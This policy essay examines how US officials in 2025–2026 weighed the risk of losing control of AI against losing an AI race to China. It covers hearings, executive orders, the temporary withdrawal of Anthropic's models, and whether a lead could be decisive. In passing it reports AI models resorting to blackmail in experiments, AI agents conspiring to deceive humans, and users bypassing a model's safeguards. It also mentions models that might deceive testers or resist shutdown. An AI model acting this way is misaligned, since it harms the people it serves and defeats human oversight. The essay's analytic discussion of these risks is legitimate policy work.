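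This is a version of the argument for safety through a lead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead because it would give America time to stop, whereas Clark relied on American developers being more careful than Chinese ones. If they are, an American victory makes loss of control less likely. Clark's evidence was that DeepSeek's models lacked the misuse precautions that Anthropic and others applied. That supports his view of misuse risk, but the blackmail results help his case less, since American models also resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the export controls he recommended.

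Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, thought safety and speed were conflicting values, and asked Clark how much getting safety right would reduce America's chance of winning. Clark replied that he had seen no such trade-off so far, because people buy more cars when cars have airbags. Johnson said he wanted to believe this. He put the same question to Mahnken, who answered "Absolutely" and said that too much attention to safety could reduce speed. Later, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked whether the law should require outside checks on some high-risk uses of AI. Clark, who had earlier played down the trade-off, said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

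Several members heard a warning about AI in general and turned it into a question about China. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail experiment should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, and Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI might behave well for six months and then change. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI might soon do its own research in ways people can't always control, then asked which red line America must not let China cross. Beall gave his answer about systems that build their successors, an answer that applies to any country. Moran said he absolutely agreed and that America had to win this race.

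Moran may have had a coherent position in mind, since a dangerous system might be worse in Chinese hands than in American ones. But if AI becomes dangerous when it starts to build its own successors, the danger exists even if an American company gets there first. Only Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised this directly. She asked whether loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

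Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, spoke only about the race, and his questions were about chips and electricity. He expected the first country with superintelligence to become the superpower of the century, and wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the "fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Some people at the hearing took loss of control very seriously, but party membership didn't predict which ones. In 2026 another Republican, Eli Crane of Arizona, asked a panel that included Beall whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Min.

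### Trump and his allies in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown, so the administration had to say publicly whether it thought the danger was real. President Trump answered the next day in Ireland. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he said "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but added that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Wall Street Journal* also carried his remarks.

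On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. "It's a hoax," Trump said, and added that robots were not going to take over the world, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he also blamed the campaign for a slowdown on political opponents or a Chinese scheme. This is the plainest denial of loss of control by any senior official on the record, and it goes further than ranking that risk below a Chinese victory.

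Other remarks he made that weekend seem less consistent with denial. He allowed for guardrails but didn't name any. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard America needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", which suggests he saw something to guard against. *US Must Beat China* reports that he said winning would help address the risks of AI. These remarks are consistent with his denial if he thought robots would never take over but expected lesser harms, such as cyberattacks, that a leading country could handle better.

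Trump's remark about winning resembles the argument for safety through a lead, but it doesn't include Aschenbrenner's pause. Trump wanted to keep the lead, and the reports of his remarks don't explain how winning would make AI safer. *US Must Beat China* paraphrases the remark, so his own words may have been vaguer.

Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" sounds like a belief in decisive strategic advantage. Yet during the call with Huang, he described data centres as a source of wealth and called them "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of oil can consistently deny that it will take over the world. Oil made countries rich without giving any of them permanent power over the rest, so if Trump meant the comparison seriously, he had good reason to want to lead but much less reason to think that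 any slowdown would be disastrous.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, did not deny the risk as Trump had. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* quotes him as wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and he proposed one big meeting with the industry. He also insisted that America must not lose its edge over China and said that nobody needed to panic. Two days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, on 15 September, he said that a moratorium would lose America that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports this, citing Reuters.

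Johnson's position is closest to ranking the dangers, since he acknowledged one from AI but gave priority to China. By "run away" he might have meant a loss of control, or only that the technology develops faster than the law. Like the American Enterprise Institute's warning, his remark about a moratorium didn't mention that one might reduce risk. It was also odd to propose self-regulation that week, because the companies had just said they needed to coordinate.

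Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the dangers most explicitly. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, and in September he said that nothing else would matter if China won. Qi, again citing Reuters, reports that he added that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create. His remarks suggest that he accepts that AI can do harm but considers China getting ahead the greater danger. None of them shows that he counts extinction among the possible harms.

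If "nothing else would matter" is literally true, a Chinese victory would be about as bad as human extinction. Even then, whether America should race would depend on how likely each outcome is, and Bessent gave no probabilities.

### What Sacks objected to

David Sacks, an investor who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, was the White House's AI czar in 2025. He made his 2026 statements as an influential adviser who no longer held that post, though journalists describe his role inconsistently. In May 2026, Politico Magazine's *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026) described him as a former czar who still had significant influence. In September, he was co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, and Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, called him a White House AI adviser.

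According to Politico Magazine, he objected in May that a papal document on AI would use safety as a reason to give governments "sweeping power" over the technology, which he thought would lead to an Orwellian surveillance state. On 13 September he told the companies that he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In another post, quoted in *US Must Beat China*, he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it.

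Sacks supported, at least rhetorically, the right of America's best laboratories to slow down voluntarily, and objected to the government's involvement. None of the four routes leads to this position. If falling behind China were the gravest danger, he should have been alarmed by a voluntary slowdown too, because it would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

His objection can be added to the comparison as a further harm of restraint. If regulating AI requires surveillance and gives the state too much power, that counts against regulation even if loss of control is likely, but not against companies stopping voluntarily. Sacks also didn't say in his posts how likely loss of control is. He only said what the companies should do *if* their models frightened them, and he may simply have been calling their bluff.

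Sacks did recognise one danger, the misuse of AI. He told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and he mentioned this to show that their motives were selfish. He also suspected them of "regulatory capture", or using rules to protect established companies from newer rivals, which Vance had warned about in Paris.

Trump also distrusted the companies' motives, but he thought strong regulation would destroy them, not protect them from competition as Sacks believed. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks and Trump could both be right about different rules. But if regulation would bankrupt the companies, their request for it is some evidence that they were sincere.

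### The routes they took and how the reasons changed

The table gives the closest route for each speaker and the main thing their words leave unsettled.

| Speaker | Closest route | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Denial, with a hint of safety through a lead | Which risks he thinks winning would reduce |
| Bessent | Ranking | Whether he thinks loss of control could happen at all |
| Mike Johnson | Ranking | What he means by AI that runs away |
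| Vance | Ranking, put as a question | Whether he would join a pause if China did |
| Sacks | None of the four | How likely he thinks a catastrophe is |
| Mahnken | Ranking | How much speed he would give up for safety |
| Clark | Safety through a lead | Whether American developers can control their own models |
| Beall | None for superintelligence, where he favours mutual limits | How to race commercially without speeding it up |

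None of these people argued that American restraint would be futile in the strict sense, meaning that China would build the same dangerous systems anyway. This is surprising, because the argument would have let officials agree with the companies about the danger while regretting that restraint was pointless. Vance and Speaker Johnson made half of the argument when they said that China might gain from an American pause, but they never said that the accident a pause was meant to prevent would then happen in China.

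American officials most often ranked catastrophic risk below the danger of a Chinese victory, but none of those who did so attempted the comparison this requires. They described a Chinese victory vividly but said little about how much a particular form of restraint would increase its likelihood, and nothing about how much safer that restraint would make anyone. Several also treated all forms of restraint as the same.

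The stated reasons changed between 2025 and 2026. In Paris, Vance argued mainly from economic opportunity, and hostile governments were a secondary theme. By September 2026, China was the first reason that Trump, Johnson and Bessent gave for not slowing down. Vance had already used that argument in Rome, and the House committee had talked about little else. The president also explicitly rejected the danger of AI taking over, which was new, as Vance had not mentioned that danger in Paris.

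The officials were also answering different questions. No prominent American executive was proposing a slowdown at the Paris summit in 2025, so Vance could talk about factories. In September 2026, after some industry leaders had asked for both a slowdown and regulation, a reporter asked Trump directly whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. A politician whose beliefs hadn't changed might have sounded more dismissive in 2026 than in 2025. Vance, the only one of the five officials whose remarks on AI risk from both years are included here, became gloomier rather than more dismissive, though about different things.

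### What public speech can show about belief

In September 2026, Trump had several reasons to sound unworried about AI, whatever he believed. The midterm elections were about seven weeks away, and voters of both parties were turning against the data centres he supported. Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month. If Trump had said he was frightened of AI, he might have weakened his position in any talks about it and alarmed investors.

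A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks a president is equally likely to truly dismiss the danger or to fear it privately. A president who dismisses it has a 60% chance of publicly calling it a hoax, while one who fears it but wants to keep people calm has a 30% chance. Hearing the president say "hoax" should then raise the observer's confidence that he truly dismisses the danger from 50% to 67%, a much smaller increase than if the observer took the statement at face value.

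Remarks that are awkward for the speaker are more informative. Vance gained nothing obvious by admitting that he didn't know whether the government could pause, and Dusty Johnson gained nothing by telling a hearing about American leadership that its witnesses had probably scared the hell out of many members. Johnson's fear was probably sincere, but he still concluded that America had to win rather than show restraint.

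Some of these officials may also have had no settled belief. Within about two days, Trump dismissed the fears, allowed for guardrails and reportedly promised that winning would help with the risks. He could have said all of this after thinking through the chance of losing control, or he could have never thought about it and simply answered each question as it came. "Denial" describes his public position, whether or not he had considered the evidence and rejected it.

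Officials' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are, because acting requires them to give up more, although they can act for mixed reasons too. Three months before Trump called the fears a hoax, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models because officials feared that users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

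## What the administration did about dangerous models

An official who thinks AI can't escape human control has no reason to spend time or money on preventing it. One who accepts the danger but considers a Chinese victory worse should still take precautions that barely slow development. One who wants a lead for the sake of safety needs a plan for using it, including some idea of when to slow down. Officials' conduct is less useful for distinguishing those who deny the danger from those who think American precautions are pointless, because neither group will spend much on precautions.

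The test has to match each action to the danger it addresses, because a government can work hard to stop hackers from misusing AI and still believe that AI will never act on its own. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration did a great deal about misuse, especially for a government that had promised not to regulate, but very little about loss of control.

### Orders and plans in 2025

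Biden's AI order of October 2023 made developers of the most advanced models share their safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office and counted the requirement among his predecessor's most "radical practices", according to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy, but did not require them to consider whether a measure made AI safer.

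This is weak evidence of denial. Sharing a test result takes far less time than running the test, so an official who ranked the dangers rather than denying them might have kept the requirement. But the administration objected less to the requirement itself than to the regulation that might follow, later writing that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The review also let agencies keep measures that hindered no one. Loesel reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was still testing models before release, with the developers' consent, and that more laboratories joined that month.

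The January order also gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July under the heading "Winning the Race". Most of it is about developing AI faster. It called for agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related money. It also recommended reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to see whether they burdened AI innovation, and exempting many data-centre projects from environmental review.

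Under the administration's plan, CAISI would evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. The risks listed are cyberattacks, the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. CAISI would also check Chinese models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour.

In another section, the White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It wanted the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to start a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control systems, and robustness against people who try to make a model fail. Government and academic experts would also hold a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses.

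People who fear loss of control want this research, but the White House gave a different reason for it. It said unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". A general can't rely on a weapon whose behaviour he can't predict, whether or not he thinks it might turn on humanity. The programme could therefore reduce the danger even if its sponsors didn't believe the danger was real. It also wouldn't slow AI development, so it is the kind of precaution to expect from someone who thinks losing to China is the greater danger.

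Safety researchers were pleased. Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS called the programme "great to see", though he also wanted work on how AI systems interact. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) praised the section on evaluating models but warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The section on interpretability has no budget or deadline.

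The plan's strictest precaution concerns biology. Any institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce the requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The burden falls on biology laboratories and their suppliers. The White House asked for partnership instead of precautions that might have slowed AI developers.

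The White House had several uses for a lead in AI, none of which involved slowing down. The plan says that because America is ahead, the risks in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Seeing a danger early lets a country prepare its defences, which is a real safety benefit. Aschenbrenner had a different benefit in mind, in which the leader uses the time to stop and make its own AI safe. The White House also wanted to turn the lead into "an enduring global alliance" of countries that use American AI, and to enforce chip export controls more tightly. Its later decisions about selling chips to China are a way to judge whether it really put adversary risk first.

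The administration's tone had not changed by December 2025. In an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### The order of June 2026

What changed the administration's conduct was hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the next executive order to that announcement. (The centre is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of Trump.)

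Less than two weeks before he signed the order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar one because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The final version allows 30, which indicates how much delay officials would accept.

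The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
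3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as the time before a public release. The public might therefore wait longer.

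How much the review slows a company depends on what the race is about. The company can train its next model while the government examines the finished one, so its best private systems need not fall behind, though it loses sales and perhaps some of what it would have learned from customers. For someone whose main fear is Chinese military power, then, the review is a precaution with fairly little downside. It would be different if the company had to stop all other work during each review. A company that finished three covered models a year and spent the full 30 days on each would then lose 90 days, about a quarter of its time, and nobody who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive should accept that.

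The administration presented the order as serving both security and American leadership. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, lists the order's aims as better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. In a social media post that the law firm King & Spalding quotes, the White House denied overseeing models at all, saying "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

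Congress's researchers noted that the order is narrow. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into AI, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds. For instance, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but had not specifically asked for money to run one in 2027.

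A presidential memorandum issued three days later comes closer to addressing loss of control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires that AI systems adopted for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The requirement covers the government's own use of AI, not what companies build or run for themselves.

### Withdrawing Anthropic's models and limiting OpenAI's

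The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the administration under export control law that barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

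The government didn't publish the directive, so the best account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, the company that received it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that officials apparently believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

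As written, the ban left American citizens free to use both models. That makes some sense if the worry is foreign hackers or spies, but none if the worry is loss of control, because an AI system that pursues its own aims is no safer when its user is American.

However, the scope of the restrictions may reflect the available law more than what the administration feared. Garekar explains that the government had to use export controls because no American law deals specifically with AI safety. Even export law was a poor fit. In May 2025, the administration had rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for the trained parameters of AI models, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review blog.

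On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that it had worked to ensure "America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to safeguards that Anthropic had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the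 government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He seems to have meant something close to national loyalty, whereas AI researchers use the word for getting a system to do what people intend, which is the central problem in preventing loss of control.

Some observers doubted that danger was the real motive. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were continuing a feud with Anthropic. The company had tried to insist on limits to the military use of its AI, and the administration had responded by trying to label the company a risk to the defence supply chain. If the withdrawal was mostly revenge, it is almost no evidence of what officials believed about AI.

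The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI was not feuding with the White House, yet the restrictions delayed its broad launch by about 12 days. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was only partly voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), an essay of 26 June, says both cases confirm that the supposedly voluntary order had really set up a licensing system.

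These restrictions were more disruptive than the light precautions of 2025. Fable was off the market for 19 days, and the ban on foreign employees could have slowed Anthropic's research as well as its sales. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned that such limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The administration would not have taken this risk if it had thought falling behind China was the only serious AI danger. It evidently thought the risk of hacking justified a delay of two or three weeks.

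### The unpublished framework

The order required agencies to finish the voluntary framework by 1 August, and the White House announced that they had. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

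Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for documents on the administration's AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the withheld documents, which totals 30 records and 60 pages. The government withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, under exemptions for classified material, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

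Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a hacker who knew exactly how the National Security Agency tests models could look for ways around the tests. It is harder to justify withholding the legal authority for the framework, which Protect Democracy also asked for. The secrecy also makes it harder to judge the administration's conduct, since those seven pages could contain tests for loss of control. The order gives little reason to expect such tests, because it defines covered models by their hacking ability.

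### Whether this was selective denial

The table sets out which danger each measure mainly addressed and how much speed it cost.

| Measure | Main danger addressed | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of January 2025 | Adversary risk | None, as they removed constraints |
| Model evaluations in the Action Plan | Misuse | Little |
| Interpretability and control research in the Action Plan | Loss of control, though the stated reason was military reliability | None |
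| Order of June 2026 | Misuse, above all hacking | Up to 30 days before partners get a model |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Misuse, apparently by foreigners | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Probably misuse | About 12 days |

The administration plainly did not deny that AI is dangerous, but it may have denied that AI could be dangerous on its own, as Trump did publicly by September. Its conduct mostly fits Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre, a weapon that is dangerous in the wrong hands.

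An official could defend the emphasis on hacking by arguing that Mythos had already demonstrated its hacking ability, while nobody had yet seen an AI take over a country. An AI would also need hacking ability to escape human control, so the government's tests should catch many of the models that would worry people who fear loss of control. But a hacking test measures what a model can do when asked, not whether it would deceive its owners or resist being switched off. A review before release also comes too late if a system gets out of control while its developer is still using it privately.

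The best evidence for selective denial is that the published order doesn't include a check for whether a model deceives its testers. The government was already going to have each covered model for up to 30 days, so the check would have added little or no delay. Someone who took loss of control seriously but ranked it second should have wanted the check. CAISI may do something similar under its own agreements, and the secret framework may too. Without evidence of that, the omission looks more like disbelief in the risk than a judgement about priorities.

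The "too early" defence also weakened during 2026. Garekar reports that by September a series of hacks had shown that AI agents could conspire to deceive humans. The president responded by planning a meeting with AI executives and rejecting a slowdown.

The administration's published measures show least sign of using a lead over China to make AI safer. None of them sets a threshold at which American companies would stop building more capable systems, or includes a plan for bargaining with Beijing while the United States is ahead.

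The June measures weaken one common objection to restraint, that it is pointless for the US to hold back alone because China will soon have the same technology. Chinese hackers would presumably get a model as good as Mythos eventually, but the administration still thought it worth delaying American models so that defenders had time to repair their software. People who fear losing control of AI also want to slow down to allow time to make it safe. Their case is harder in one respect, because a company can often fix a software flaw in days or weeks, while nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe.

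## Whether a lead in AI can be decisive and permanent

The June restrictions delayed American companies by two or three weeks. That delay should alarm anyone who thinks a lead of a few months could bring lasting control of the world, but it would hardly matter to someone who thinks of AI as an industry like cars or aircraft. These two people disagree about how a lead turns into power and how long that power would last.

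### How a lead could become decisive

The process would have four steps:

1. AI takes over most AI research. A company can run many copies of a good AI researcher, so its research speeds up.
2. A head start of a few months becomes worth years of progress at the old speed.
3. The leading country applies its AI to military problems, such as breaking into enemy networks, designing weapons, shooting down missiles and finding submarines.
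4. It disarms or subdues its rival before the rival's AI catches up.

Suppose the United States automates AI research three months before China, and its progress then becomes ten times as fast. By the time China automates its own research, America has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old speed. If China also speeds up tenfold, it needs three months to reach that level. It is still three months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. An intelligence explosion therefore makes each month of a lead more valuable but doesn't necessarily make the lead longer. In this example, America has about three months to complete the last two steps.

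A tenfold speed-up is not a far-fetched assumption. Rendall and colleagues note that more than half the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the think tank RAND, Karl Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from the third step. They are attacks that no other state can withstand, defences that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools that can "reprogram" a rival's political system. Economic growth would probably take years to affect the military balance, so a state with a lead of only a few months would have to rely on the other three.

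### Whether the lead would grow

In their Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that self-improving AI might give a country a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns. So far, each further step in a model's performance has taken several times as much computing power as the one before. If American progress slowed for this reason, China would close the gap once its own AI began to improve itself.

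This is a good reason to doubt that progress would keep accelerating, but it isn't conclusive. The pattern describes what happens when a company uses more computing power with roughly the same methods, and automated researchers would also look for better ones.

Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, factories and electricity to become the limits. If they are right, chips matter more than today's models, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With equally efficient software, America could run about seven times as many automated researchers as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year while America kept far more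 chips, and better ones.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment at four buildings from satellite images, used the heat it could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the buildings already in operation have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

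The 7% figure compares two sites, and the national shares show a smaller gap between the two countries. Even so, China will find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One obstacle is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

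Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which counts of chips inside China omit. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and nearly as much as Colossus 2. According to Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Washington and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to block rented chips, smuggled chips and the copying of American models all at once. China's advantage is electricity, and Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) reports that the country's huge power station building programme could help it narrow the gap.

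The American lead in computing power also depends on what America chooses to sell. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, discusses this in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The administration apparently believed that the sales would earn money and spread American standards without endangering the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A government would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up if it truly believed that falling behind was permanent.

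### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

A decisive lead would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, as Katzke and Futerman noted. The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND volume that even superintelligence is unlikely to make this possible. The leading country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a single surprise attack or stop nearly all of them in flight.

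A surprise attack has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. It depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, the attacker still has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and could lose a city to a launcher that survives. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate these odds, because it would have no real attacks to learn from.

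The rival would also respond, and Fearon describes many ways it could do so without equally good AI. It could build decoys, or put its missile submarines in a large lake such as Qinghai, where enemy vessels can't hunt them. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't predict the plan unless it has enough information to predict the toss.

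Missile defence would have to be almost perfect, and an enemy could get around it in many ways. Its missiles can change course unpredictably, and it can smuggle small nuclear devices into cities or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Cyberattacks might disable the systems that carry launch orders, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary. The attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow its rival's government before the rival repaired the systems.

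Having a much larger economy than a nuclear-armed country does not remove the threat from its weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If AI made America's economy ten times larger, America would still have to consider whether North Korea might destroy Los Angeles.

Fearon's argument is most convincing when the rival has time to respond. He concedes that delays could matter, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least in the short run. New submarines take years to build, so a rival with three months' warning would have to rely largely on the weapons it already had and on quick measures such as dispersing them. But the leader would face delays too. Once its AI had designed a better missile shield, people or robots would still have to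 build the factories, make thousands of interceptors and learn to use them. A rival that needs only a few weapons to get through would have an easier task than the leader.

Fearon also mentions Edward Geist's stronger claim that AI could never combine sensor data well enough for a successful surprise attack, because the calculation would be too large for any computer. This is less persuasive than the argument from practical obstacles, because a proof that a problem is intractable usually concerns its hardest cases, and an attacker might face an easier one.

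The most serious gap in Fearon's case concerns psychological manipulation. He admits he doesn't know what could be done if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He thinks AI is more likely to spread distrust than to get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wants, but he gives much less argument for this than for his claims about missiles and submarines.

### How followers catch up

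Even if AI could eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, the leader would have to use that ability before its rival had it too. Countries have found it hard to keep AI research to themselves. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson also give several examples of ideas spreading between America and China. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, whose parameters were public, and Meta reportedly assembled teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1 so good.

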